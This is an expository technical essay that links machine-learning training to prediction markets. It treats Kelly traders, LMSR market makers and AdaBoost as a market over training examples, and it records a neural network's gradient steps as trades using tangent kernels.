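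Changing when traders are paid can fix this. *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, Millin and Geras, 2012) shows that paying out after every example produces Bayesian updates, while letting traders bet on the whole training set before paying out all at once produces updates of mixture weights. If Kelly traders spread their money evenly over the examples, each trader's wealth is multiplied by the average, over the examples, of the probability it gave to the actual outcome divided by that outcome's price. In the example, this average is exactly 1 for both traders when they are equally rich, so the price stays at 0.6.

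### How attitudes to risk combine beliefs

Kelly traders value money by its logarithm. With this logarithmic utility, the clearing price is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs, which machine-learning researchers call a mixture of models. *Machine Learning Markets* also derives the price for other utilities. With exponential utility, −e^(−*W*) for wealth *W*, the price of each outcome is proportional to the geometric mean of the traders' beliefs, a product of models. If traders care only about expected winnings and cannot go into debt, the price of a yes-or-no security is the wealth-weighted median belief.

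For beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4, the product gives 0.62, close to the mixture's 0.6. If the second belief is 0.01 instead, the mixture gives 0.41 but the product gives only 0.17, because in a product a trader who is nearly certain that something won't happen can almost veto it.

Wealth has no effect on the product, because a trader with exponential utility makes the same bets whether rich or poor. *Machine Learning Markets* also considers traders whose belief is the market price multiplied by a factor of their own. If they have exponential utility, the final price is proportional to the product of their factors. Softmax gives a neural network's output the same form, to the extent that the network's logits are a sum of contributions from its parts. The paper does not make this comparison, but the comparison suggests that subnetworks treated as traders would combine as a product, and that their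 wealth would have to be defined some other way.

The choice of utility also determines whether it matters how we count the traders. Storkey and colleagues study isoelastic utilities, which include the logarithm. Traders with these utilities stake amounts proportional to their wealth, so replacing one trader with two copies, each with half the money, leaves the price unchanged. With exponential utility, each copy has as much influence on the price as the original trader. Duplicating the trader who believes 0.4 in the example would move the price from 0.62 to 0.55. Training sets contain many near-duplicates, so anyone who treats data points as traders has to decide whether ten copies of a web page count as one trader or ten.

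### Classifiers with budgets

These markets can be trained like any other classifier. Barbu and Lay (2011), in *An Introduction to Artificial Prediction Markets for Classification*, give each participant a budget and a betting function, which specifies what fraction of the budget to stake on each class, given the input and the prices. The price is set so that the total budget stays the same whichever class turns out to be correct. In the simplest version, a participant stakes a fixed fraction η of its budget and divides it according to its predicted probabilities *h*. Its budget β then becomes

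$$(1-\eta)\beta + \eta\beta\,\frac{h_y}{c_y},$$

where *y* is the correct class and *c*ᵧ its price. With η = 1 this is the Kelly settlement. Barbu and Lay prove that, with stakes that ignore the price and a suitably scaled step, such updates perform stochastic gradient ascent on the likelihood of the training labels, with the square roots of the budgets as parameters.

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, is a market of this kind with equal, fixed budgets. Barbu and Lay let the budgets change. They grew 50 trees on each of 31 standard datasets and made every leaf a participant that bet only on inputs that reached it. The simplest market had significantly lower error than their own random forest on 22 datasets and significantly higher error on none. A version in which bets shrank as prices rose did better than the forest on 19.

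Most of the gains were small. Error fell from 16.6 to 14.1 per cent on the sonar dataset, from 2.8 to 2.0 on car evaluations and from 43.2 to 43.1 on poker hands. The forest and the markets used the same trees, so the gains come from the budgets and the betting rules, and the comparison is a fairly clean test of whether budgets help. On 54 CT scans, a market built from the rules of an existing classifier raised the detection rate for lymph nodes from 79.6 to 81.2 per cent at three false alarms per scan. Detection worsened after about 16 passes through the data, so budgets can overfit too.

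One of their constructions makes each training example a trader. When a new input arrives, an example bets on its own label in proportion to its similarity to the input, or on the other label if the similarity is negative. The resulting classifier has the same form as a support vector machine, a standard method that weighs training examples by their similarity to the input, and the budgets help determine those weights. This is close to treating a trained model's data points as traders, but here the examples must stay in the market for it to make predictions. A trained neural network runs without its training set, so its data points can have traded only during training.

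### Traders who arrive at random

That is closer to the setting of *Interpreting prediction markets*, by Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid, which brings back the market maker. Traders come to it one at a time, with beliefs and wealth drawn at random from a fixed population. Each trader buys a bundle *r*, and the prices become

$$p_{t+1} = \nabla C(q_t + r_t).$$

Mirror descent has the same structure. It converts the current point into other coordinates, takes a gradient step there and converts back. Here the other coordinates are the share vector. The paper proves that if every trader's demand is the negative gradient of some function *F* with respect to price, the prices follow stochastic mirror descent on the average of *F* over the population.

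For Kelly traders, *F* is wealth *w* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between belief μ and price *p*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its derivative with respect to the price is −*w*(μ − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), the negative of the Kelly demand. If wealth and belief are independent, the price moves on average towards the population's mean belief. For a trader certain of the outcome, the divergence is −ln *p*, the logarithmic loss on that outcome. A training example with a known label can therefore be treated as such a trader, though the paper does not do this.

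In an LMSR with *b* = 10 and a price of 0.5, a trader with wealth 1 and belief 0.8 has a Kelly demand of 1.2 shares. Buying them moves the price to 0.53. With *b* = 1, the same purchase would move it to 0.77. The liquidity *b* again acts as an inverse learning rate, and the paper suggests raising it in proportion to √*t* so that the price settles.

As a shortcut, the calculation has traders choose their bundles as if the price would stay fixed during the purchase, and the market maker adjusts it only afterwards. An ordinary LMSR would charge more for the same bundle, possibly more than the trader has. The proof also relies on independent draws from an unchanging population, which shuffled training data only approximate.

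In the paper's simulations, the current price was often far from the traders' mean belief, while the running average of past prices stayed close to it. When the beliefs came from a US election survey, the average was much more reliable at *b* = 1, and at *b* = 10 the current price was better only in the early trades. The final step of stochastic gradient descent is noisy for the same reason, so the last price, or the last set of weights, may poorly summarize what the traders collectively believed.

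### Parameters as traders

Traders can also be the parameters of a model. Hu and Storkey (2014), in *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning*, give each trader a risk measure ρₙ, which scores how risky its holdings are. A trader buys from the market maker whenever this lowers its risk by more than the purchase costs. If *h*ₙ is the bundle that trader *n* holds, every such trade also lowers

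$$C\Big(\sum_n h_n\Big) + \sum_n \rho_n(h_n).$$

A trade changes one trader's risk and the amount paid to the market maker, but no other trader's risk. Because of path independence, the payments add up to the change in *C*. The traders therefore minimise a shared objective without being given it. This part of the argument does not require *C* to be convex.

To recover logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, Hu and Storkey create one security for each input feature and assign one trader to each security. The number of shares the trader holds is the model's weight on that feature. *C* is the average loss on the training data, and each trader's risk is a penalty on the square of its weight. When the traders take turns making small improvements, the market performs coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time. With a single trader who can buy every security, it performs ordinary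 gradient descent instead.

The objective is the same in both cases, so where we draw the boundaries between traders can change the algorithm. It also affects how gains are accounted for. If traders take turns, their gains add up exactly to the fall in the objective, but when all the weights move at once, as in gradient descent, the gains each trader would have made alone may not add up to their combined gain.

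A trader's wealth doesn't affect these decisions. Hu and Storkey use risk measures for which an extra unit of cash lowers risk by exactly one unit, whatever else the trader holds, so two traders who differ only in how much cash they have make the same trade.

### Profit without a good forecast

It would be tempting to conclude that a profitable market is an accurate one. Zhu, Soen and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning in Betting Markets*, show that this fails for whoever sets the prices. A bookmaker who thinks the probability is *g* faces Kelly bettors whose average belief is $\bar\mu$. If the prices of the two outcomes sum to 1, the bookmaker's expected profit per unit of bettors' wealth is

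$$\frac{(p-g)(\bar\mu-p)}{p(1-p)}.$$

This is positive only if the price lies strictly between the two beliefs, and it is zero if the price equals either one. If the bookmaker's estimate is *g* = 0.5 and the crowd's is $\bar\mu$ = 0.7, the most profitable price is 0.60, and the expected profit is 0.04.

Bookmakers who can charge a margin also profit from disagreement. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the bookmaker's belief and the bettors' average belief are both 0.5, but the bettors are polarised. The most profitable prices are 0.71 for one outcome and 0.63 for the other. Rescaling these prices to sum to 1 gives the first outcome a probability of 0.53, which is still above 0.5. The market makers that correspond to learning algorithms accept a loss in return for information, so their profit would be the wrong training objective.

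Traders' profits can also be a poor measure of their accuracy if some traders stake their money badly. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that a Kelly bettor may take money from traders who forecast better but do not follow the Kelly criterion, which may make the market's forecast worse.

### What wealth does

When they do, traders with poor records lose money and, with it, influence over the price. Suppose an event occurs in 16 of 20 rounds, and two traders who put its probability at 0.8 and 0.4 start with equal wealth. By the end, the second trader has about 0.1 per cent of the money and can keep betting, but those bets will hardly move the price.

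Traders can lose too much influence if the world changes, since a trader with a long bad record needs a long good one to recover. One remedy is for traders to stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to staking the full amount after moving one's belief part of the way towards the market price. When their simulated traders staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread, and the price behaved like a frequency of past outcomes in which each round counts 4 per cent less than the one after it.

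Silencing can also remove specialists who are generally wrong but right about a few unusual cases. Barbu and Lay avoid this by letting participants abstain. In their illustration, the positive examples lie inside a triangle, and each of six classifiers bets only on points on one side of one edge. The three that cover the outside are always right and build up large budgets, while the other three are often wrong and end up with small ones. Inside the triangle, only the three with small budgets bet, and since they agree, the market still classifies every point correctly.

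Ordinary gradient descent does not adjust a data point's influence according to its wealth. A mislabelled example that has raised the loss on the evaluation example in every pass through the data gets the same learning rate in the next pass. One can calculate its negative profit, but the training algorithm never uses that number. A market that adjusts influence by wealth is therefore a different learning algorithm from the one that trains most neural networks.

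## Boosting as a market over training examples

Data points can also be the securities, which parts of the model trade. Boosting, which combines many poor classifiers into an accurate one, has this structure, and its profits add up exactly to an improvement on the training data.

### How AdaBoost works

*The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) uses a spam filter as an example. The rule "if the email contains 'buy now', call it spam" is no help with most emails, but it does better than guessing, which makes it a weak classifier. Finding many weak classifiers is easier than finding ones that make up for each other's mistakes. AdaBoost, from Freund and Schapire's *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (1997), finds them by putting more weight on the training examples that earlier classifiers got wrong.

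Suppose there are *m* training examples, each with an input *x*ᵢ and a label *y*ᵢ of +1 or −1. AdaBoost gives every example a weight of 1/*m* and then repeats three steps:

1. A base learning algorithm finds a classifier *h* whose weighted error *e*, the total weight of the examples it gets wrong, is below 1/2.
2. The classifier receives a coefficient $\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$, which is larger for more accurate classifiers.
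3. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each mistake by $e^{\alpha}$ and every other weight by $e^{-\alpha}$ (here *e* is the base of natural logarithms), then divides them all by their sum *Z*.

The final model is a weighted vote. It adds up $f(x) = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x)$ and predicts the sign of the total. With the coefficient above, the mistakes and the correct examples each contribute $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$ to the sum in the third step, so

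$$Z = 2\sqrt{e(1-e)}.$$

If four examples have equal weights and a classifier gets one wrong, its error is 1/4, its coefficient is ½ ln 3 = 0.549, and *Z* is 0.866. The misclassified example's weight rises to 1/2 and the others fall to 1/6 each. Under these new weights, the same classifier has an error of exactly 1/2, no better than a coin toss. Freund and Schapire point out that this is true after every round: the classifier just added always has an error of 1/2 under the updated weights.

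### Classifiers that sell what they get right

Freund and Schapire derived AdaBoost from a generalisation of Weighted Majority, whose weights are LMSR prices. In AdaBoost, the training examples take the place of the experts, and each weak classifier supplies one round of losses. An example's loss is 1 if the classifier gets it right and 0 otherwise, so weight moves to the hard examples. Chen and Vaughan turn experts into securities and losses into trades. Neither paper combines the two mappings, but together they give a market over training examples.

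In this market, each example is a security in an LMSR with *b* = 1, and its share count is

$$q_i = -y_i f(x_i).$$

The quantity $y_i f(x_i)$ is the example's margin, which is positive when the vote so far is right. Schapire notes that AdaBoost's weights are proportional to $e^{-y_i f(x_i)}$, and these weights are the LMSR prices at *q*. A high price means the vote does poorly on the example.

A weak classifier trades by selling α shares of every example it gets right and buying α shares of every example it gets wrong. At the opening prices this would bring in α(1 − 2*e*), where 1 − 2*e* is the classifier's edge, the total price of the examples it gets right minus the total price of those it gets wrong. If the edge is positive, some examples are mispriced, because the classifier gets some right that the market still prices as difficult.

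Now let *r* be the bundle it trades. The cost function $C(q) = \ln\sum_i e^{q_i}$ changes by

$$C(q+r) - C(q) = \ln\frac{\sum_i e^{q_i + r_i}}{\sum_i e^{q_i}} = \ln\sum_i p_i e^{r_i} = \ln Z.$$

Since *Z* is below 1, this cost is negative, so the market maker pays the classifier −ln *Z*. In the example with four data points, the classifier would have received 0.275 if the whole trade had been made at the opening prices, but the price movement reduces this by 0.131, to 0.144. AdaBoost's coefficient is the trade size that maximises this payment.

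The classifier also ends up holding shares, some of them negative. The shares never pay out, because AdaBoost never draws an outcome, but we can value them at the closing prices. At those prices, the examples the classifier bought make up half of the total price and the examples it sold make up the other half, so the holding is worth nothing and the whole profit is −ln *Z*. The holding's value can change afterward, because later trades move the prices.

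Suppose a second classifier gets a different example wrong. Its error is 1/6, its coefficient is 0.805 and *Z* is 0.745. The prices become 0.3 for the first mistake, 0.5 for the second, and 0.1 for each of the others. At these prices, the first classifier's holding is worth −0.22, which would turn its profit into a loss of 0.08. Its error has fallen to 0.3, so it could profit by trading again. To record how much a classifier improved the vote when it joined, the accounts must use the prices at that moment.

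A third classifier gets only one of the examples with weight 0.1 wrong, so its coefficient is 1.099 and its *Z* is 0.6. The vote now classifies all four examples correctly, although each classifier gets one wrong.

Profits telescope as they do in any cost-function market. The cost function starts at ln *m*, so after *T* rounds

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-y_i f(x_i)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} Z_t.$$

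Every misclassified example contributes at least 1 to the sum on the left, so the training error is at most the product of the *Z* values. This bound is standard in the boosting literature. Under the market interpretation, the classifiers' combined profit equals the fall in the logarithm of the average exponential loss. In the example, the product is 0.387, so the vote can be wrong on at most one of the four training examples, and it is wrong on none.

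The limit on the market maker's loss, ln *m*, is also the total profit above which the classifiers' vote must classify every training example correctly. *C*(*q*) is never smaller than the largest share count, so the smallest margin is at least the classifiers' total profit minus ln *m*. For 1,000 examples, ln *m* is about 6.9. A classifier with a weighted error of 0.4 collects 0.0204, so 339 such classifiers are enough.

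AdaBoost chooses the size of each trade to suit the classifier's error. If every classifier's error is at most 1/2 − γ, Freund and Schapire's bound on AdaBoost's training error after $T$ rounds is $e^{-2\gamma^2T}$. Applying their generalised Weighted Majority directly, with a fixed learning rate, gives only $e^{-\gamma^2T/2}$, so it needs four times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

### When a profitable trade always exists

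Whether boosting can continue depends on the classifiers available. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) treat this question as a game in which one player sets the weights on the examples and the other chooses a classifier. The weights are the prices in the market version. The second player wins the total weight of the examples the classifier gets right. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that if both players may randomise, it makes no difference who commits first.

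Under the weak learning condition, for any prices there is a classifier with an error of at most 1/2 − γ, so the price-setter can't hold the other player below 1/2 + γ. By the theorem, the other player can then commit in advance to one mixture of classifiers that gives at least 1/2 + γ of its votes to the correct label on every example. At most 1/2 − γ of the votes are wrong, so every example has a margin of at least 2γ when we divide the margin by the sum of the coefficients to put it between −1 and 1.

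The converse follows by averaging. If a vote has a margin of at least 2γ on every example, then at any prices its classifiers have an average edge of at least 2γ, so at least one has an edge that large.

Suppose there are four classifiers, each wrong on a different one of the four examples. The lowest price among the examples is never more than 1/4, so the classifier that gets that example wrong has an error of at most 1/4. γ is therefore at least 1/4, and by the theorem some vote has margins of at least 1/2. Equal votes achieve this, because three classifiers are right and one is wrong on every example.

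The same table of right and wrong answers also describes online prediction, where the weights are on the classifiers and the examples arrive one at a time. Freund and Schapire show that boosting is the dual of that game, with the players' roles reversed. In market terms, either the classifiers are securities and the examples supply the trades, or the reverse, and the table alone does not determine which.

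If the weak learning condition fails, boosting can reach prices at which no classifier profits. A classifier with an error of 1/2 has a coefficient of 0 and a *Z* of 1, so it neither trades nor earns anything. If a classifier has an error above 1/2, its negation could profit. So if the class contains the negation of each of its members, boosting stops exactly when every classifier has an error of 1/2.

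At that point every possible vote has a price-weighted average margin of zero, so no vote built from the class can be right on every example. The stopping point is also a global minimum of the exponential loss, because the cost function is convex in the coefficients and its slope with respect to each coefficient is minus the corresponding classifier's edge.

This can happen with four points at the corners of a square, where opposite corners have the same label and neighbouring corners have different ones. Any classifier that compares a single coordinate with a threshold gets two points right and two wrong, so boosting cannot start at equal prices. A decision tree with two levels of questions classifies all four correctly. So even when there is no profitable trade with one class of classifiers, there may still be one with a richer class.

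An error of 1/2 is the right threshold only if all mistakes are equally serious. *Of Dice and Games* (2024) proves that when some mistakes are more serious than others, the threshold is the value of a related zero-sum game.

When the weak learning condition holds, trading can continue forever, and the prices may never settle. Researchers had long asked whether AdaBoost's weights always approach a repeating cycle if it picks the best classifier in each round. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) proves that they do not always, using a counterexample with 2,500 examples and eight classifiers that was constructed with the help of language models. At any prices, one of these classifiers has an edge of at least 1/5. In Freund and Schapire's fixed-rate version, the average of the weights over all rounds approaches an optimal strategy for the player who sets them, even if the weights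 themselves do not settle.

Trading can also continue after the vote makes no errors on the training examples. Schapire describes an experiment on recognising letters in which the margins kept growing and the test error kept falling after that point. Larger margins give a better bound on test error, but the bound is loose. The statistician Leo Breiman found a classifier that had uniformly better margins than another but worse test accuracy. Profits on the training examples are therefore an imperfect guide to performance on new ones.

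### Descent in function space

Gradient boosting extends the method to other losses. At each stage, it calculates how fast the loss on each training example would change if the model's prediction for that example rose slightly. It then fits a weak learner to the negatives of these rates and adds a small multiple of that learner to the model. With the squared loss ½(*y* − *f*)², the negative gradient is the residual *y* − *f*, so if the model predicts 3 for an example whose true value is 5, the next learner's target for that example is 2.

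Boosting is gradient descent on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. The gradient is defined only at the training inputs, and the weak learner, usually a small decision tree, extends it to new inputs. *Generalized Boosting Algorithms for Convex Optimization* (2011) describes the method as gradient descent restricted to certain directions. A learner's edge then measures how close the best permitted direction is to the true gradient.

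Changing the loss changes the market. Take the logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-y_i f(x_i)})$, which is cross-entropy for two classes. If we again set $q_i = -y_i f(x_i)$, the total loss is

$$C(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\left(1 + e^{q_i}\right).$$

This is the cost function of *m* separate two-outcome LMSRs, one for each example. An example's price is the probability the model gives to the wrong label, and the prices no longer sum to 1. Schapire gives the corresponding example weights but not the market interpretation, which follows by substitution.

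The logistic market is less sensitive to mislabelled data. Under the exponential loss, an example with an unnormalised margin of −3 has 20 times the weight of one with a margin of 0. Under the logistic loss, it has only 1.9 times the weight, because no price can exceed 1.

### How far neural networks fit

Some neural networks are built by boosting. Emami and Martínez-Muñoz (2019), in *Sequential Training of Neural Networks with Gradient Boosting*, train a few neurons at a time on the errors left by earlier groups, then join the groups into one network with a single hidden layer. *Boost Like a (Var)Pro* (2026) also trains its weak learners one at a time, so only one has to be in memory. In *Operator Boosting Produces Pareto-Efficient PDE Surrogates* (2026), each weak learner is a neural operator, a network that maps one whole field of values to another. Each learner in these models is a separate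 term in a sum, so the boosting accounts apply to these models too.

Deep networks are harder to fit into this scheme, because later layers work on the output of earlier ones. The best candidate is the residual network, in which each block adds a correction to its input. If $g_t$ is the representation that enters block *t*, then

$$g_{t+1}(x) = g_t(x) + f_t(g_t(x)).$$

The final representation is therefore a sum of the blocks' outputs. But the blocks produce lists of features, not votes, and one linear classifier at the top reads them all. Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, get round this by attaching a temporary linear classifier to each block. Let $s_t(x)$ be the temporary classifier's output for $g_t$, multiplied by a coefficient. The contribution of block *t* is the change in this score,

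$$s_{t+1}(x) - s_t(x).$$

These differences telescope to the network's output, up to a constant factor. Huang and colleagues do not mention markets, but their example weights are again LMSR prices. Each block earns −ln *Z* by replacing the previous score, much as a trader in Hanson's market replaces the previous forecast.

The BoostResNet algorithm trains the blocks in order and does not go back to earlier ones. The training error after *T* blocks is at most $e^{-T\gamma^2/2}$ if each block improves enough on the one before and successive blocks do not counteract each other. The required improvement is relative, so raising the edge from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, counts as γ² = 0.2. If 25 blocks all reached this level, the bound would fall to 8 per cent.

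Huang and colleagues found that BoostResNet learned faster than ordinary end-to-end training on a network of 25 blocks, but did not end up more accurate. On photographs of house numbers, BoostResNet reached 93.8 per cent test accuracy after 300 million gradient updates, against 83 per cent for end-to-end training. When they refined the boosted network end to end and gave both methods 20 billion updates, both reached 96.8 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images of objects and animals, BoostResNet was ahead early on, with 82.1 per cent against 80, but the refined network finished behind, with 88.1 per cent against 90.0. Refinement changes every block at once, so the accounts from boosting no longer describe the finished model.

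Zozoulenko, Cass and Gonon (2025), in *Random Feature Representation Boosting*, found a similar pattern. Each of their blocks computes fixed random features, and training fits only a linear map from these features to the gradient. On classification datasets of up to 5,000 examples, the method averaged 85.3 per cent accuracy, against 85.1 for end-to-end residual networks, and trained in about an eighth of the time. End-to-end training eventually overtook it on three of four larger datasets. Even in this method, the top classifier is refitted after each new block, which changes how much the earlier blocks contribute to the output.

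One can also treat the steps of ordinary training, instead of the layers, as the weak learners. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, write a trained network as its initial function plus the change made by each update. For a small step with learning rate η, the change in the prediction on an input *x* is approximately

$$\Delta f_t(x) \approx -\eta\sum_i K_t(x, x_i)\, g_i,$$

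where $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction on training example *i*. The kernel $K_t$ measures how strongly an update on one input affects the prediction on another. Gradient-boosted trees obey a formula of the same form. For the logistic loss, the size of $g_i$ is also the example's price in the market above, although Jeffares and colleagues do not use market terms.

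A tree's kernel, however, spreads a total weight of 1 evenly over the training examples in the same leaf as *x*, no matter how unusual *x* is. A network's kernel has no such limit. When Jeffares and colleagues tested both models on increasingly unusual inputs, the network's accuracy fell faster, and its kernel took more extreme values.

Network training is hard to treat as boosting mainly because later steps alter earlier contributions. Boosting freezes each weak learner once it has joined the sum, so deleting one from the finished model removes exactly what it added. A network's updates, however, all go into the same parameters. For example, a model's prediction might be the product of two parameters, *u* and *v*, which both start at 1. The first step raises *u* to 2, and the prediction goes from 1 to 2. The second raises *v* to 3, and the prediction goes to 6. Undoing only the change to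 *u* would then lower the prediction by 3, although that change added only 1 when it happened.

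## Recording a neural network's gradient steps as trades

A training step has a definite effect on the loss when it happens, even if later steps change what it contributed. If the loss is cross-entropy, the reduction in loss equals the profit on a trade under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR).

### Logits as a share vector

Take one evaluation example with input *x* and correct class *y*, and let *z* be the network's logits for *x*. Imagine an LMSR with *b* = 1 that has one security for each class and has sold $z_j$ shares of security *j*. Its prices are the softmax of *z*, so they equal the network's predicted probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is

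$$\ell(z) = \ln\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y = C(z) - z_y.$$

A training step changes the parameters, which moves the logits for *x* from *z* to *z′*. In the market, this is a purchase of the bundle *z′* − *z*, which costs *C*(*z′*) − *C*(*z*). Only security *y* pays out, so the buyer receives $z'_y - z_y$. The profit is

$$(z'_y - z_y) - \left[C(z') - C(z)\right] = \ell(z) - \ell(z'),$$

which is exactly the fall in loss.

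The derivation uses only the logits before and after the step, so it holds for any architecture, optimiser and step size, and even for weights edited by hand. The loss need not be convex in the parameters. The profits telescope, so over a whole run they add up to the initial loss minus the final loss.

The identity above follows by substitution from a result of Abernethy and Frongillo. They proved that a trade in any cost-function market earns the amount by which it reduces a Bregman divergence between the securities' payoffs and their prices. For the LMSR, that divergence is the cross-entropy. Their examples are data compression, regression and betting on labels. They do not treat a network's logits as shares, so the identity is not one of their theorems. They also proved a converse, that a market in shares can reproduce only losses built from a Bregman divergence. With any other loss, one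 could still record how much each step lowered it, but the record would not correspond to shares bought at market prices.

Suppose a network that distinguishes three classes starts with logits (0, 0, 0) for some input. One step moves them to (1, 0, 0) and the next to (1, 1, 0). The first step buys one share of class 1 for ln(*e* + 2) − ln 3 = 0.45, and the second buys one share of class 2 for 0.31. If class 1 is correct, the first share pays 1 and the second pays nothing. The profits are then 0.55 and −0.31, and their total of 0.24 is the fall in loss from 1.10 to 0.86. The same two steps have different profits if another class is correct:

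| Correct class | Profit of first step | Profit of second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | −0.31 | 0.24 |
| 2 | −0.45 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| 3 | −0.45 | −0.31 | −0.76 |

A step's profit is therefore defined only for a particular evaluation example. A step that adds the same number to every logit makes zero profit on every example, because buying an equal number of each share costs exactly what those shares pay out.

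A language model predicts a token at every position in a text, so each position has its own market, with a security for every token in the vocabulary. The profit on a passage is the sum of the profits at its positions. Because all these markets depend on the same parameters, a single update is a trade in all of them.

Some market makers for human traders also share parameters across contracts. *ParlayMarket* (Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes one for bets on combinations of events. It has one parameter for each event and one for each pair of events, so a trade in one contract also moves the prices of related contracts. Ten events have 1,024 possible joint outcomes but need only 55 parameters. The market maker's prices all come from one joint probability distribution, which keeps them consistent with one another, whereas a network's predictions on different inputs have no such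 constraint.

### What a training example trades

So far the trader has been a whole training step. To find what one training example trades, suppose a gradient descent step uses only that example, with input $x_i$. Let $p_i$ be the network's predicted probabilities for it, and let $t_i$ be the vector with 1 at the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is $p_i - t_i$.

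Now let *J*(*x*) be the matrix of derivatives of the logits for input *x* with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the step changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J(x_i)^{\top}(t_i - p_i).$$

Multiplying by *J*(*x*) gives the approximate change in the logits for any other input:

$$\Delta z(x) \approx \eta\, K(x, x_i)\,(t_i - p_i), \qquad K(x, x_i) = J(x)\,J(x_i)^{\top}.$$

*K* is called the tangent kernel, and Jeffares and colleagues used it to compare networks with boosted trees. If the model has a single output, *K* is the dot product of that output's gradients at the two inputs. So the training example's order at *x* is the product of the learning rate, the tangent kernel, and the label minus the prediction.

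On the example's own input, the dot product of $t_i - p_i$ with the order is never negative, so the order does not lower the correct logit relative to the probability-weighted average of all the logits. A small enough step therefore lowers the example's own loss, unless the gradient of that loss is zero. If the kernel at that input is a multiple of the identity matrix, the order has the same form as a trade that someone certain of the label would make in Nueve and Waggoner's quadratic-fee market.

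A linear classifier shows how a training example's order changes at other inputs. The classifier's tangent kernel is the dot product of the training and evaluation inputs, multiplied by the identity matrix. Suppose the learning rate is 1, the model gives all three classes equal probability, and the training example has label 1 and an input of length 1. The example's order on its own input is (0.67, −0.33, −0.33). If the dot product with an evaluation input is 0.5, the order there is half as large. It earns 0.30 on an evaluation example in class 1 and loses 0.20 on one in class 2. If the dot product is −0.5, the order changes sign and loses 0.36 on an evaluation example in class 1.

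In a deep network, two inputs count as similar when their gradients are similar, even if the inputs themselves look far apart. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks can be any distance apart but are all close in gradient space.

A market for buying data uses orders close to these. *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (2017) develops an earlier design by Waggoner, Frongillo and Abernethy that has a separate market for each input. People arrive one at a time, each holding a data point. A person with the point $(x_i, y_i)$ buys a contract that amounts to $k(x, x_i)$ shares of label $y_i$ in the market at each input *x*, where *k* is a fixed measure of similarity. If people have bought 0.8 and 0.5 shares of "cat" and 0.3 of "dog" at some input, an LMSR with *b* = 1 prices "cat" at 0.73. The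 paper shows that such prices follow FTRL, with past examples weighted by their similarity to *x*.

Unlike the kernel market, a network has a kernel that changes as its parameters change, and its orders shrink as the model learns. An example whose label already has a probability of 0.99 buys almost nothing, whereas the holder of a data point in that market buys the same amount at any price.

### Adding up the orders

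The final logits for an input are the initial logits plus everything that the training examples bought there. Domingos proved this in the limit of very small steps, without using the language of markets. For a model with a single output *f*,

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_i \int_0^T K_t(x, x_i)\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f(x_i)}\,dt.$$

The proof starts from the rate at which the output changes, which is the output's gradient times the rate at which the parameters change. In the small-step limit, the parameters change at a rate equal to minus the sum of the examples' loss gradients. The chain rule turns each example's term into a tangent kernel times a loss derivative, and integrating over the run gives the formula.

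Domingos then rewrites the sum as a kernel machine, a model that predicts by comparing a new input with stored training inputs:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b.$$

*Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains that with a Gaussian kernel, the closest training samples are responsible for the prediction. Domingos uses the path kernel, the tangent kernel integrated over the training run. The coefficient $a_i$ is the average of $-\partial\ell_i/\partial f(x_i)$ over the run, weighted by the tangent kernel. Domingos concludes that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, and doubts that deep learning discovers new representations of the data. He also likens gradient descent to boosting, with a tangent-kernel machine as the weak learner in each round.

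Domingos acknowledges that the coefficients depend on *x*, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine. Suppose a training example's error is 0.9 early in training and 0.1 later. Its coefficient is about 0.9 for a test input where the kernel is large only early on, and about 0.1 for one where the kernel is large only later. This dependence weakens the claim that the network is a kernel machine, but it matters little for the accounts, which use only the sum of the orders.

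Real training also takes finite steps. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) found that the steps used in practice stray far enough from the smooth path to cause significant errors. They removed the error by fixing each training example's gradient at its value at the start of the step and averaging the test input's gradient along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones.

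If a step raises both *u* and *v* from 1 to 1.5 in the earlier model, whose output is *u* times *v*, the output rises from 1 to 2.25. The gradient at the start gives a rise of only 1, while the average gradient along the line from the old parameters to the new ones gives the correct 1.25. Using the average gradient also makes the tangent-kernel order exact. But if a batch contains several examples, the line depends on all of them, so one example's exact order depends partly on the others.

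Bell and colleagues also combine the steps into a single kernel machine with fixed coefficients, but they take log-probabilities as the network's outputs. The derivative of the loss is then −1 for the correct class throughout training. With raw logits it is $p_i - t_i$, which changes from step to step, so their argument does not apply. Both choices give the same profits, because log-probabilities are logits shifted by the same amount for every class.

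### Orders under other optimisers

The order formula assumes plain gradient descent, but practitioners often use momentum, which carries past gradients into later steps, or Adam, which also rescales each parameter's update according to the recent size of its gradients. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends Domingos's formula to both methods and to training on random batches. Under momentum, an example's order continues into later steps with exponentially declining weight, while Adam's rescaling changes the kernel. The extended formulas describe the expected output over random batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate. They require a smooth network, which excludes networks with the widely used ReLU units because these have a kink at zero.

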